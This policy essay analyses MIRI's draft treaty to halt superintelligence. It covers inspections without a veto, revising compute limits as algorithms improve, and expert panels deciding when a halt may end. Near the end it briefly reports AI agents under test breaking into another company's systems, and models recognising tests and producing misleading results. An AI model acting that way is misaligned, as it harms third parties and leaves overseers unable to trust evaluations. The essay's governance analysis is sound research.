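A refusal would be some evidence of guilt, but how much depends on the rule. Suppose the Americans think there is a 10% chance that the factory is illegal, and that a guilty government always refuses. If an innocent government refuses with probability r, perhaps to protect military secrets, the chance of guilt after a refusal is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9r)

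This is only 18% when r is one half, but 69% when r is one in 20. The numbers are illustrative, but they show a drawback of the veto. When refusing is legal and carries no penalty, innocent governments will do it often, which makes a refusal weak evidence of guilt. Under the chemical convention's rule, an innocent government would usually let the inspectors in, so a refusal would be much stronger evidence.

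Scher and colleagues answer that each power can fall back on its own verification effort and the CTB's data. In the Sichuan case this would help the Americans somewhat, because sales records and transfer logs might show that 5,000 chips had gone missing on their way to a nearby data centre. But the CTB has no instruments at undeclared sites, so the Americans would still not know what was in the factory.

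Sharing everything also discourages governments from using the CTB. If the United States gave the CTB a satellite image or an intercepted call to support an inspection request, China would receive a copy and might work out how the Americans got it. The United States would probably keep its best evidence to itself, and the other parties would have to take its accusation on trust.

An innocent government would also suffer, because intelligence services make mistakes. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The false alarm ended after a standoff of several weeks, when Saudi officials searched the ship with American experts present and found no such ingredients. Without a similar search in Sichuan, the Americans could only drop the matter, apply pressure or, if they were frightened enough, attack the factory.

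The draft's approach is good enough for very large sites, which intelligence services can identify from outside with some confidence. It is weak for clusters of a few thousand chips, which would become more dangerous if algorithms kept improving.

### The record of inspections without consent

There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite the favourable voting rule. States have made many accusations without requesting one. Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay, and Britain accused Russia of secretly making the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

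Governments may hold back from requesting a challenge inspection because a request can reveal what their spies know, and because the accused state may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they have cleared it. Challenge inspections may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. But the OPCW's experience suggests that removing the veto would not be enough to get governments to request inspections, and that inspections should be frequent enough for a request to seem normal.

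The IAEA can call for a "special inspection" if a state's explanations and routine visits don't give it enough information. In 1992, Romania's government invited one to expose plutonium work done under the dictatorship it had replaced. The inspection went smoothly, but it only shows how inspections go when the host government wants them.

North Korea is the more relevant case. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. The agency demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, but inspectors never carried out the special inspection. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

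The demand did turn a technical discrepancy into an open refusal 13 years before the test, and it led to negotiations that froze plutonium production at the Yongbyon nuclear complex for eight years. A halt treaty might not have that much time, because a hidden data centre with 5,000 chips could finish a training run at the limit in six days.

Iraq shows how much force it can take to get inspectors into sites against a government's wishes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Inspectors had the legal right to go anywhere at any time, but Iraq obstructed them even though it had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it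 would not give up documents about the nuclear programme. In 1992 Iraq kept another team out of the agriculture ministry for about three weeks.

UNSCOM's inspectors destroyed many of Iraq's weapons, but their searches did not uncover everything. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge number of documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missiles. Kamel went home six months later after being promised a pardon, and was killed within days. His case is good evidence for Scher and colleagues' emphasis on insiders and on lasting protection for them. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Nobody could impose inspections like these on the United States or China.

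Iran is the current test of inspectors' access. It had restricted the IAEA since 2021, but the agency still visited its main enrichment plants until Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran's highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

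A declaration can be of little use if nobody checks it. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

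Attempts to restore access have failed so far. After Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspections to resume (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). In August, Iran's atomic energy chief insisted on a special protocol for sites damaged in war (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the end of November, Iran again rejected the IAEA's demands and called for condemnation of the US-Israeli strikes (ANI, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

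The sites remain closed to inspectors despite Iran's legal duty and the Board's majority. The bombing wrecked the known enrichment plants, but it also gave Iran an argument for keeping inspectors out, and the agency lost track of movable material. Chips can also be moved, so a state that attacked a suspected data centre under the MIRI draft might destroy the building and lose its best chance of finding the rest of the hardware.

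### Inspections without a veto

The veto on inspections is the part of the MIRI draft that most needs changing. One fix would be to bar an accused member from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty do. In a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, so each power could inspect the other whenever it liked, up to the annual limit.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and the 2010 New START treaty allowed 18. Neither side needed the other's permission for each inspection. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 20 could likewise become a quota that each power may use as of right. Regular use would make a request seem less like an accusation, and governments would not have to reveal their evidence to justify one.

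The missile treaties, however, covered sites that the two sides had listed, while a halt treaty would have to cover any building. Inspectors would need good intelligence to choose where to make their 20 visits. If a country had 2,000 buildings that could house a thousand chips, and only one was illegal, 20 random visits would have a 1% chance of finding it. Each power would also worry that the other was using its quota to look around military bases. Managed access would reduce that risk but make the inspections less informative.

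The United States and China both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so both have accepted in principle that inspectors may come without their consent. But a 1998 American law lets the president refuse any inspection under the convention that may threaten national security, and neither country has ever had to admit a challenge team. Their ratification suggests that they might sign a similar rule for superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that they would obey it. An inspection quota would at least test their willingness to admit inspectors at ordinary sites before either country had a serious accusation to make.

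## Power to change compute limits as algorithms improve

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to build an equally capable system. Inspectors could therefore find every hidden data centre and still fail to prevent superintelligence. Someone needs the power to change the limit, probably faster than governments amend most treaties.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

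The two thresholds for new models, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, come with a separate one for existing models.

| Training computation | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the run and get approval | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training of new models | 2 years |

The times are for the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues assume that its chips do eight-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which is realistic but optimistic. That is about two and a half times as fast as sixteen-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak.

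The limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can stop people from using the released models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications. Their own figures cast doubt on this, because a small unmonitored cluster needs two years to reach the limit for a new model but only ten weeks for an old one, which may already be much more capable.

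MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities than computation, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities. "Scaling laws" predict how accurately a larger model will guess the next piece of text. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that this accuracy is hard to translate into real abilities, and that the laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that the methods known before the treaty cannot produce superintelligence with so little computation.

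### How fast efficiency improves

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Researchers often express a gain as "effective compute":

effective compute = efficiency gain × training FLOP

If methods become three times as efficient, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10²⁴.

The draft assumes a threefold algorithmic gain every year, a figure from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first stage of training. Several later estimates are higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 and found a gain of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used both a statistical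 model and direct comparisons between AI models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this work and adds its author's best guess.

| Source | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparisons | 10× | 2× to 400× |
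| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Other sources give figures close to the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

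The ranges are so wide because the data are poor. In a direct comparison, researchers look for models that reach the same score with less and less computation, and they often have only a handful to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Naively compounding that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Epoch AI's author assumed in an earlier paper that all companies have equally good methods at any moment, and accepts a critic's point that this could have exaggerated the growth rate as much as ninefold. Companies also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

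Researchers disagree about the causes too, and the causes matter more to a treaty than the exact rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements work much better at large scale. The switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounted for most of the gain at 2023 levels of computation. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 can do in under a minute, a decade of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain. Epoch AI calculates that the same results imply a 2.2-fold gain per year at 10²³ FLOP. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

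If this is right, a cap on computation would also slow efficiency gains, because developers could no longer use methods that help only in bigger runs. But Epoch AI suspects that most recent gains came from better data. Some of that data comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Distillation lets developers catch up with an existing model with little computation but is a poor way to surpass it, so it threatens rules against the spread of dangerous models more than it threatens a ban on superintelligence.

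The yearly gain under a halt could therefore be well below tenfold, or far above it if existing models took over the research. One estimate from Epoch AI gives about a 15% chance that automated AI research would bring five orders of magnitude of progress in one year. Negotiators should therefore not build a treaty that works only if the yearly gain is threefold.

### What happens to a fixed limit

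Let g be the yearly gain in efficiency and t the number of years since the treaty took effect. If g stays constant and applies to small clusters, the 16 unmonitored chips can match the original limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

2 years / gᵗ

To keep the two-year margin, governments would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster to 16/gᵗ chips.

| Years after the start | Time to match 10²⁴ FLOP, g = 3 | Chips allowed, g = 3 | Time, g = 10 | Chips allowed, g = 10 |
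|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 244 days | 5.3 | 73 days | 1.6 |
| 2 | 81 days | 1.8 | 7.3 days | 0.16 |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 | 18 hours | 0.02 |

At the draft's rate, the rule would cover single chips by the third year. Governments would then have to track individual machines, including powerful gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

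The limits have also weakened since MIRI published them in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted compute to train. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match it today with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the amount at which the ban begins. MIRI expected some of this and set the limits low partly because it imagined the treaty taking effect a year or two later. It also noted that recent progress appeared much faster than threefold a year.

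Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, so better methods may not make 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous. The table shows only how quickly they would use up the safety margin.

### Why the draft also restricts research

To slow these gains, Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. It allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. The CTB would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

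The article also considers approaches to AI other than today's machine learning. These might need far fewer chips, and if they succeeded, a treaty based on counting chips would not work. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist.

The main difficulty is deciding which algorithmic improvements to restrict. The draft restricts those that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. But a gain of 10% a month compounds to slightly more than threefold a year, and no single month's gain is dramatic. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, from MIRI's earlier ISIA draft, is stricter. It covers any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, and all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning. That would stop the small improvements, but also a great deal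 of ordinary computer science.

The whitelist of approved techniques gives a clearer test, but it applies only to training runs above 10²² FLOP. A better method found in secret could therefore spread among unmonitored clusters first, and the CTB might learn of it only from an informant or a leak.

### Who may change the limits

Article III lets the CTB's director-general immediately change the compute thresholds, the size limit for unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. To remain in effect after 30 days, a change needs the Executive Council's approval.

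The rule for ordinary changes is less clear. Article III has the CTB "propose" them, which implies that the council must approve them. Articles IV and XIV let the CTB make them itself, subject to a veto by either power. If a government is slow to respond, the change would be blocked under the first reading but take effect under the second. If the second reading is correct, an ordinary change is easier to keep in force than an emergency one, which was presumably unintended.

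The emergency power leaves other questions open:

- Either power can veto decisions by the CTB, and the draft does not exempt emergency changes. If a veto can end one on its first day, the 30 days mean little.
- Nothing stops a director-general from issuing the same change again when it lapses.
- The text does not limit the power to stricter rules, although it is hard to see how a delay in loosening them could endanger anyone.

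The director-general can also loosen the rules without changing the thresholds. Under Article IV, the CTB may exempt activities that the director-general considers safe, such as medical technology, and allow them more than 10²⁴ FLOP. These exemptions stand unless one of the two powers vetoes them.

In an emergency, these powers would work better for large data centres than for small clusters. If someone posted a method online that cut training computation tenfold, the director-general could lower the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and the approval threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ on the same day. Large data centres could be held to the new limits because inspectors are already there and the CTB can pause whole classes of training runs. To restore the margin for small clusters, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one or two. Police would then have to find hundreds of thousands of small, unregistered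 machines, which they could not do in 30 days, or perhaps at all. A sudden cut would also publicly confirm that the method works.

Other plans give less detail about revising limits. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like a guarantee of safety. The agency would discuss the limits with the treaty's members, and agreed limits would have legal force in each country. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* starts with thresholds of 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The summary of *A Narrow Path* contains no rule for changing limits, though the plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for that long, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 3.5 billion-fold. A plan this long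 needs a rule for revision more than most, even though such a trend is unlikely to last 20 years.

Regulators could also adjust the limits based on tests of what models can do, instead of assuming a rate of progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government learn to measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust its compute rules. The CTB's Technical Reviews division would do much the same. Both plans depend on tests that experts trust.

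### How other treaties update their rules

Members of the Montreal Protocol can change the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice. To add a new chemical, members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

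Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have been quick by diplomatic standards. The original 1987 text would have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They have always adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably made holdouts more flexible. Amendments take much longer. In 2016 the parties agreed to an amendment phasing down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

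The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates technical changes from amendments. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it. For a technical change to an annex, the OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the change passes if no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. Members can change the core rules on challenge inspections only by amendment. After the Salisbury poisoning, members used the technical procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. This took about 20 months, from the first proposal in October 2018 to June 2020.

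The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, treats a government's silence on a technical amendment as acceptance. Governments introduced this "tacit acceptance" procedure because the earlier one, which required formal acceptance, had failed. They amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times, but too few countries accepted the amendments for any to take effect. Under the 1974 convention, a two-thirds vote adopts a technical amendment, which enters into force on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

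| Procedure | Time before the change binds | Loss of strength meanwhile, g = 3 | Loss, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | None | None | None |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | 6 months after notice | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| IMO, tacit acceptance | At least 18 months | 5× | 32× |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Novichok listing | 20 months | 6× | 46× |

The last two columns show how much weaker a compute limit would become during each delay. Even the fastest existing procedure looks slow for AI, and its six months do not include the time members spend gathering evidence and negotiating. The worse problem with tacit acceptance is that a country can escape the new rule by objecting in time. Opt-outs are tolerable in shipping because ports can turn away unsafe ships, but a lower compute limit would achieve little if the country with the most chips opted out.

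The Montreal Protocol's two procedures are still a good model for deciding what to delegate. A compute threshold is like the limit on a listed chemical, because everyone already accepts that the treaty covers it and only the number changes. A ban on a new field of research is more like adding a chemical to the list, and it affects people who never agreed to any restriction. The MIRI draft covers both with the same emergency power. A better treaty would let the director-general change compute thresholds and suspend work on a specific, newly discovered method, but would require the council to approve any new category of forbidden research.

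### Whether a new limit would be law

A change that binds governments may not bind companies, as *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) shows for the United States. The Montreal Protocol banned most production of the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, but its members could allow exemptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had ignored conditions in the members' decisions, including one about using up existing stocks first. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that these decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that a court could enforce. If they were law, the judges added, Congress would have handed legislative power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

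The case concerned decisions about exemptions, not adjustments, so it doesn't show that American courts would ignore every later change to a treaty limit. Congress had already provided for adjustments in the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to speed up its own timetable if the protocol's becomes stricter, so the rule that binds companies is an American regulation. A law to implement a halt treaty could do the same, for example by requiring a regulator to apply any new limit within a range that Congress approved in advance.

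Timing would still be a problem because American regulations normally take effect at least 30 days after publication. An emergency change under the MIRI draft could therefore expire before it bound any American company, unless the regulator used an exception for urgent cases. Criminal penalties need particular care, because a researcher could otherwise go to prison for work that was legal the week before.

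Limits on research also raise free speech questions. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It relied on a law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that law was constitutional. A ban on publishing algorithms would face the same constitutional question, and many more people work on algorithms than on bombs.

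### Speed and consent

The case for delegation is that compute limits become looser while a council delays. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the council can't agree on a new limit, the old one allows three times as much effective compute each year. Requiring consensus therefore makes it harder to pass a proposal to raise the limit, but doesn't prevent the loosening caused by better algorithms.

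The argument for requiring consent is that the limits determine what each company and country may do. A director-general who mistakenly cut the limit tenfold could destroy years of lawful work, and governments would be reluctant to join a treaty that let one foreign official do this. Giving the director-general more power also increases the risk of abuse. But people could keep using existing models after an emergency cut, which would limit the damage.

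If the limits fall only as fast as efficiency rises, a developer using the newest methods can still train a model as good as before. But above the approval threshold, lawful developers would have to keep using older, whitelisted methods, so the falling limits would reduce what they could achieve. Cheats could use the new methods in secret. The CTB could whitelist a method once it became widely known, since by then the ban would mainly hurt those who obeyed it.

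*On the Gladstone Report* argues that regulators are very unlikely to lower a compute threshold once they have set it, so they should start much lower than current algorithms seem to require. The Montreal Protocol's history suggests this is too pessimistic, but in that case chemical companies had developed substitutes and could profit from a faster phase-out. AI companies would have no substitute to sell and would probably fight every cut.

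For this reason the default should favour stricter limits. An emergency cut of up to tenfold could last six months instead of 30 days, unless the United States and China both voted to end it sooner. Neither country could then block a cut alone, but each would know that the cut would expire. Six months would also give national regulators time to put the new limit into law. For slower progress, the treaty could include a schedule that lowers the thresholds every year unless the council agrees that the tests show no need for a reduction. The two countries might still refuse, since each would be agreeing in advance to some limits that it could not block alone. They would be more likely to agree if the schedule applied only to training and never required anyone to switch off an existing model.

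Raising a limit is different because it is rarely urgent, and nobody can undo it once someone has trained a dangerous model. It should require the consent of both powers and a two-thirds majority of a larger council, then a delay of several months so that other countries can examine the evidence. The same rule should cover exemptions above 10²⁴ FLOP. Otherwise, a government that could not get the limit raised would instead ask the director-general to classify its project as medical research.

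## Scientific panels and the judgment of what is safe

Before a council raises a compute limit or ends the halt, somebody has to tell it whether that would be safe. People who write plans for AI treaties often give this work to a scientific or technical body without separating three tasks:

- **Summarizing evidence** tells governments what researchers know and leaves them free to ignore it.
- **Advising on a specific rule** answers a narrower question, such as whether a threshold is still low enough, and usually ends in a recommendation.
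- **Certifying** means declaring that a system is safe or that the halt may end. If a treaty requires a certificate, governments cannot lawfully go ahead without one.

### How existing treaties use scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, summarizes evidence. Volunteer scientists assess the published research in a long report, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then review a short summary line by line with the authors until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but delegates can still have material removed. In one 2014 summary, they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

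Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to dispute the science later, though some still do. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that holding global warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. Within days, Britain asked its climate advisers to review the national target, and in June 2019 it put net zero by 2050 into law. But at UN talks in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, although none of them had blocked its summary two months earlier.

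The procedure is also slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A halt treaty would need evidence about its compute limits sooner than that, because the limits weaken every year.

The Montreal Protocol's panels advise on specific rules. The treaty's members must review their controls at least every four years, using assessments of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and the available technology. In 1989 the first panels found that the agreed cuts were too small and that industry could almost eliminate the main chemicals by 2000. In 1990 the members adopted that deadline for developed countries.

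The technology panel also advises on exemptions. A country that wants to keep using a banned chemical, such as methyl bromide, must show it has no workable substitute. A committee of experts checks the claim and recommends a quantity, and the treaty's members decide. A halt treaty could treat requests to train a medical model above 10²⁴ FLOP the same way. The applicant would have to show that neither an existing model nor a smaller run would do, and outside experts would check this before the director-general decided.

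The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 experts, whom the director-general appoints from member states' nominations. It answers the director-general's questions and has no power of its own. Asked about drugs such as fentanyl, which police might spray to knock people out, the board advised that no such aerosol is safe, because the dose that incapacitates one person can kill another. Russian forces had used one in a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the OPCW's member states voted that the convention's exception for law enforcement does not cover such aerosols.

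None of these bodies certifies anything. The eradication of smallpox is a closer precedent for ending a halt. The World Health Organization required two years without a case, under active surveillance, before a region could qualify for certification. Independent commissions visited the countries to check, and in December 1979 a global commission certified that the disease was gone. Governments could then stop vaccinating. The commission's task was easier than the one a halt treaty would create, because doctors could look for smallpox cases, while nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before someone builds one.

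### The existing AI panels

Two international groups of scientists already summarize evidence about AI. Thirty countries commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. A team of 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, published it in January 2025. An update followed that October, and a second edition in 2026.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN received more than 2,600 applications, and its secretariat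 supports the panel but does not approve the findings. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so agreement between the two groups is not fully independent confirmation.

The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The Inquirer quoted an American representative who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Two American and two Chinese experts nevertheless sit on the panel. Ukraine abstained and was concerned about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

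The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked much faster than the IPCC. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report that July. The panel (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

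In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to the brief, the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Its latest brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarized in November, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027.

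As it stands, the panel could not decide when a halt should end, for three reasons:

- The Assembly limited it to non-military AI, so it could not assess a military project.
- It reviews existing research and has no mandate to test models itself.
- Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it could describe the evidence for an alignment method but not recommend that governments rely on it.

The method of the UN Scientific Panel on AI is unclear. Its members put their names to a "broad consensus" but need not endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel is supposed to document disagreement but has not explained what counts as consensus or what happens to minority views. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' account, part of the problem lies with governments, which could not agree on detailed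 working rules and adopted a vague resolution instead.

The September brief was more open about disagreement. It notes that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). This is a fair account of the field, but it would not help a council that had to decide whether a risk was 1% or 20%. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson reject the panel's reading of the incident. They think the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and blame the company's security and oversight. Experts who cannot agree on whether a past break-in was a failure of alignment will find it much harder to agree about a system that does not exist yet.

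### What would count as evidence for ending a halt

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues leave most safety judgments to the CTB's staff, with no independent panel to check their conclusions. The staff could pause a monitored training run if they saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the pause would last until the CTB considered it safe to continue. Article XIII adds evaluations of the models from these runs.

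These reviews could support a decision to tighten the limits, but they would give weak evidence for ending the halt. All the new models would come from training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the CTB had granted an exemption. A method that keeps such models under control might fail on a far more capable one. The UN panel also reported in July that leading systems are getting better at recognizing tests and producing misleading results. If that continues, good test scores will become less reliable as models improve, when governments will most need to rely on them.

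Scher and colleagues do not say who would judge their four conditions for lifting the restrictions. The table sets out what each might involve.

| Condition | Possible evidence | Who could judge it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research has a record of success over many years | Researchers predict how permitted models will behave, then test the predictions | Independent scientists | Permitted models are much weaker than a superintelligence |
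| Experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence | Theory, and results from a series of larger models | Independent scientists | Nobody can run the decisive test safely |
| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation | Security audits and staged attempts to steal a model | Inspectors | Governments will hide weaknesses in their own security |
| A cautious, globally monitored project exists | Its rules, staff, budget and monitoring equipment | The governing council | The project's staff will want to go ahead |

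World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scientists can advise on these, but whether a society is ready for superintelligence is a political question.

A public statement from October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until a broad consensus of scientists expects developers to do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The first requirement is in one respect stricter than MIRI's condition about methods, because scientists might agree that a method works and still doubt that a particular company or government would apply it properly. The statement also requires public support, which MIRI's four conditions do not. Neither text defines consensus, and the whole decision could depend on the definition.

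### When 70% of the experts say yes

Suppose a halt has lasted 15 years and a panel of 40 experts reviews an alignment method for the first superintelligence project. On the panel, 28 of the experts (70%) judge the method adequate and 12 think it could fail catastrophically. Most of the panel once worked for AI developers.

Whether the halt ends depends on the share of votes the treaty requires and on which side has the burden of proof.

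| Share of the panel required | If supporters must prove the method adequate | If opponents must prove it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| More than half (21 votes) | Halt ends | Halt ends |
| Two-thirds (27 votes) | Halt ends | Halt ends |
| Three-quarters (30 votes) | Halt continues | Halt ends |
| All members (40 votes) | Halt continues | Halt ends |

The burden of proof should fall on those who want to end the halt, as it does on a company that wants to sell a new drug. A mistaken delay would deprive people of useful technology for years, but a mistaken approval might be impossible to reverse. Requiring the experts to be unanimous would go too far, though, because a single expert could then prolong the halt forever, and governments that saw no lawful way to end it would be more likely to leave the treaty.

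A vote also hides how worried people are. If each of the 28 puts the chance of catastrophe at a, and each of the 12 puts it at b, the panel's average estimate is

0.7a + 0.3b

If 70% of the panel's members put the risk of extinction at 1% and the other 30% put it at 20%, the average is 6.7%. It would still be 6% if the majority saw no risk. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk plainly unacceptable, and few governments would knowingly accept 6%, yet a two-thirds vote would approve the method. However, a few members can push up an average by giving extreme estimates. The panel should therefore publish every member's estimate and reasons, and the council should see the full range.

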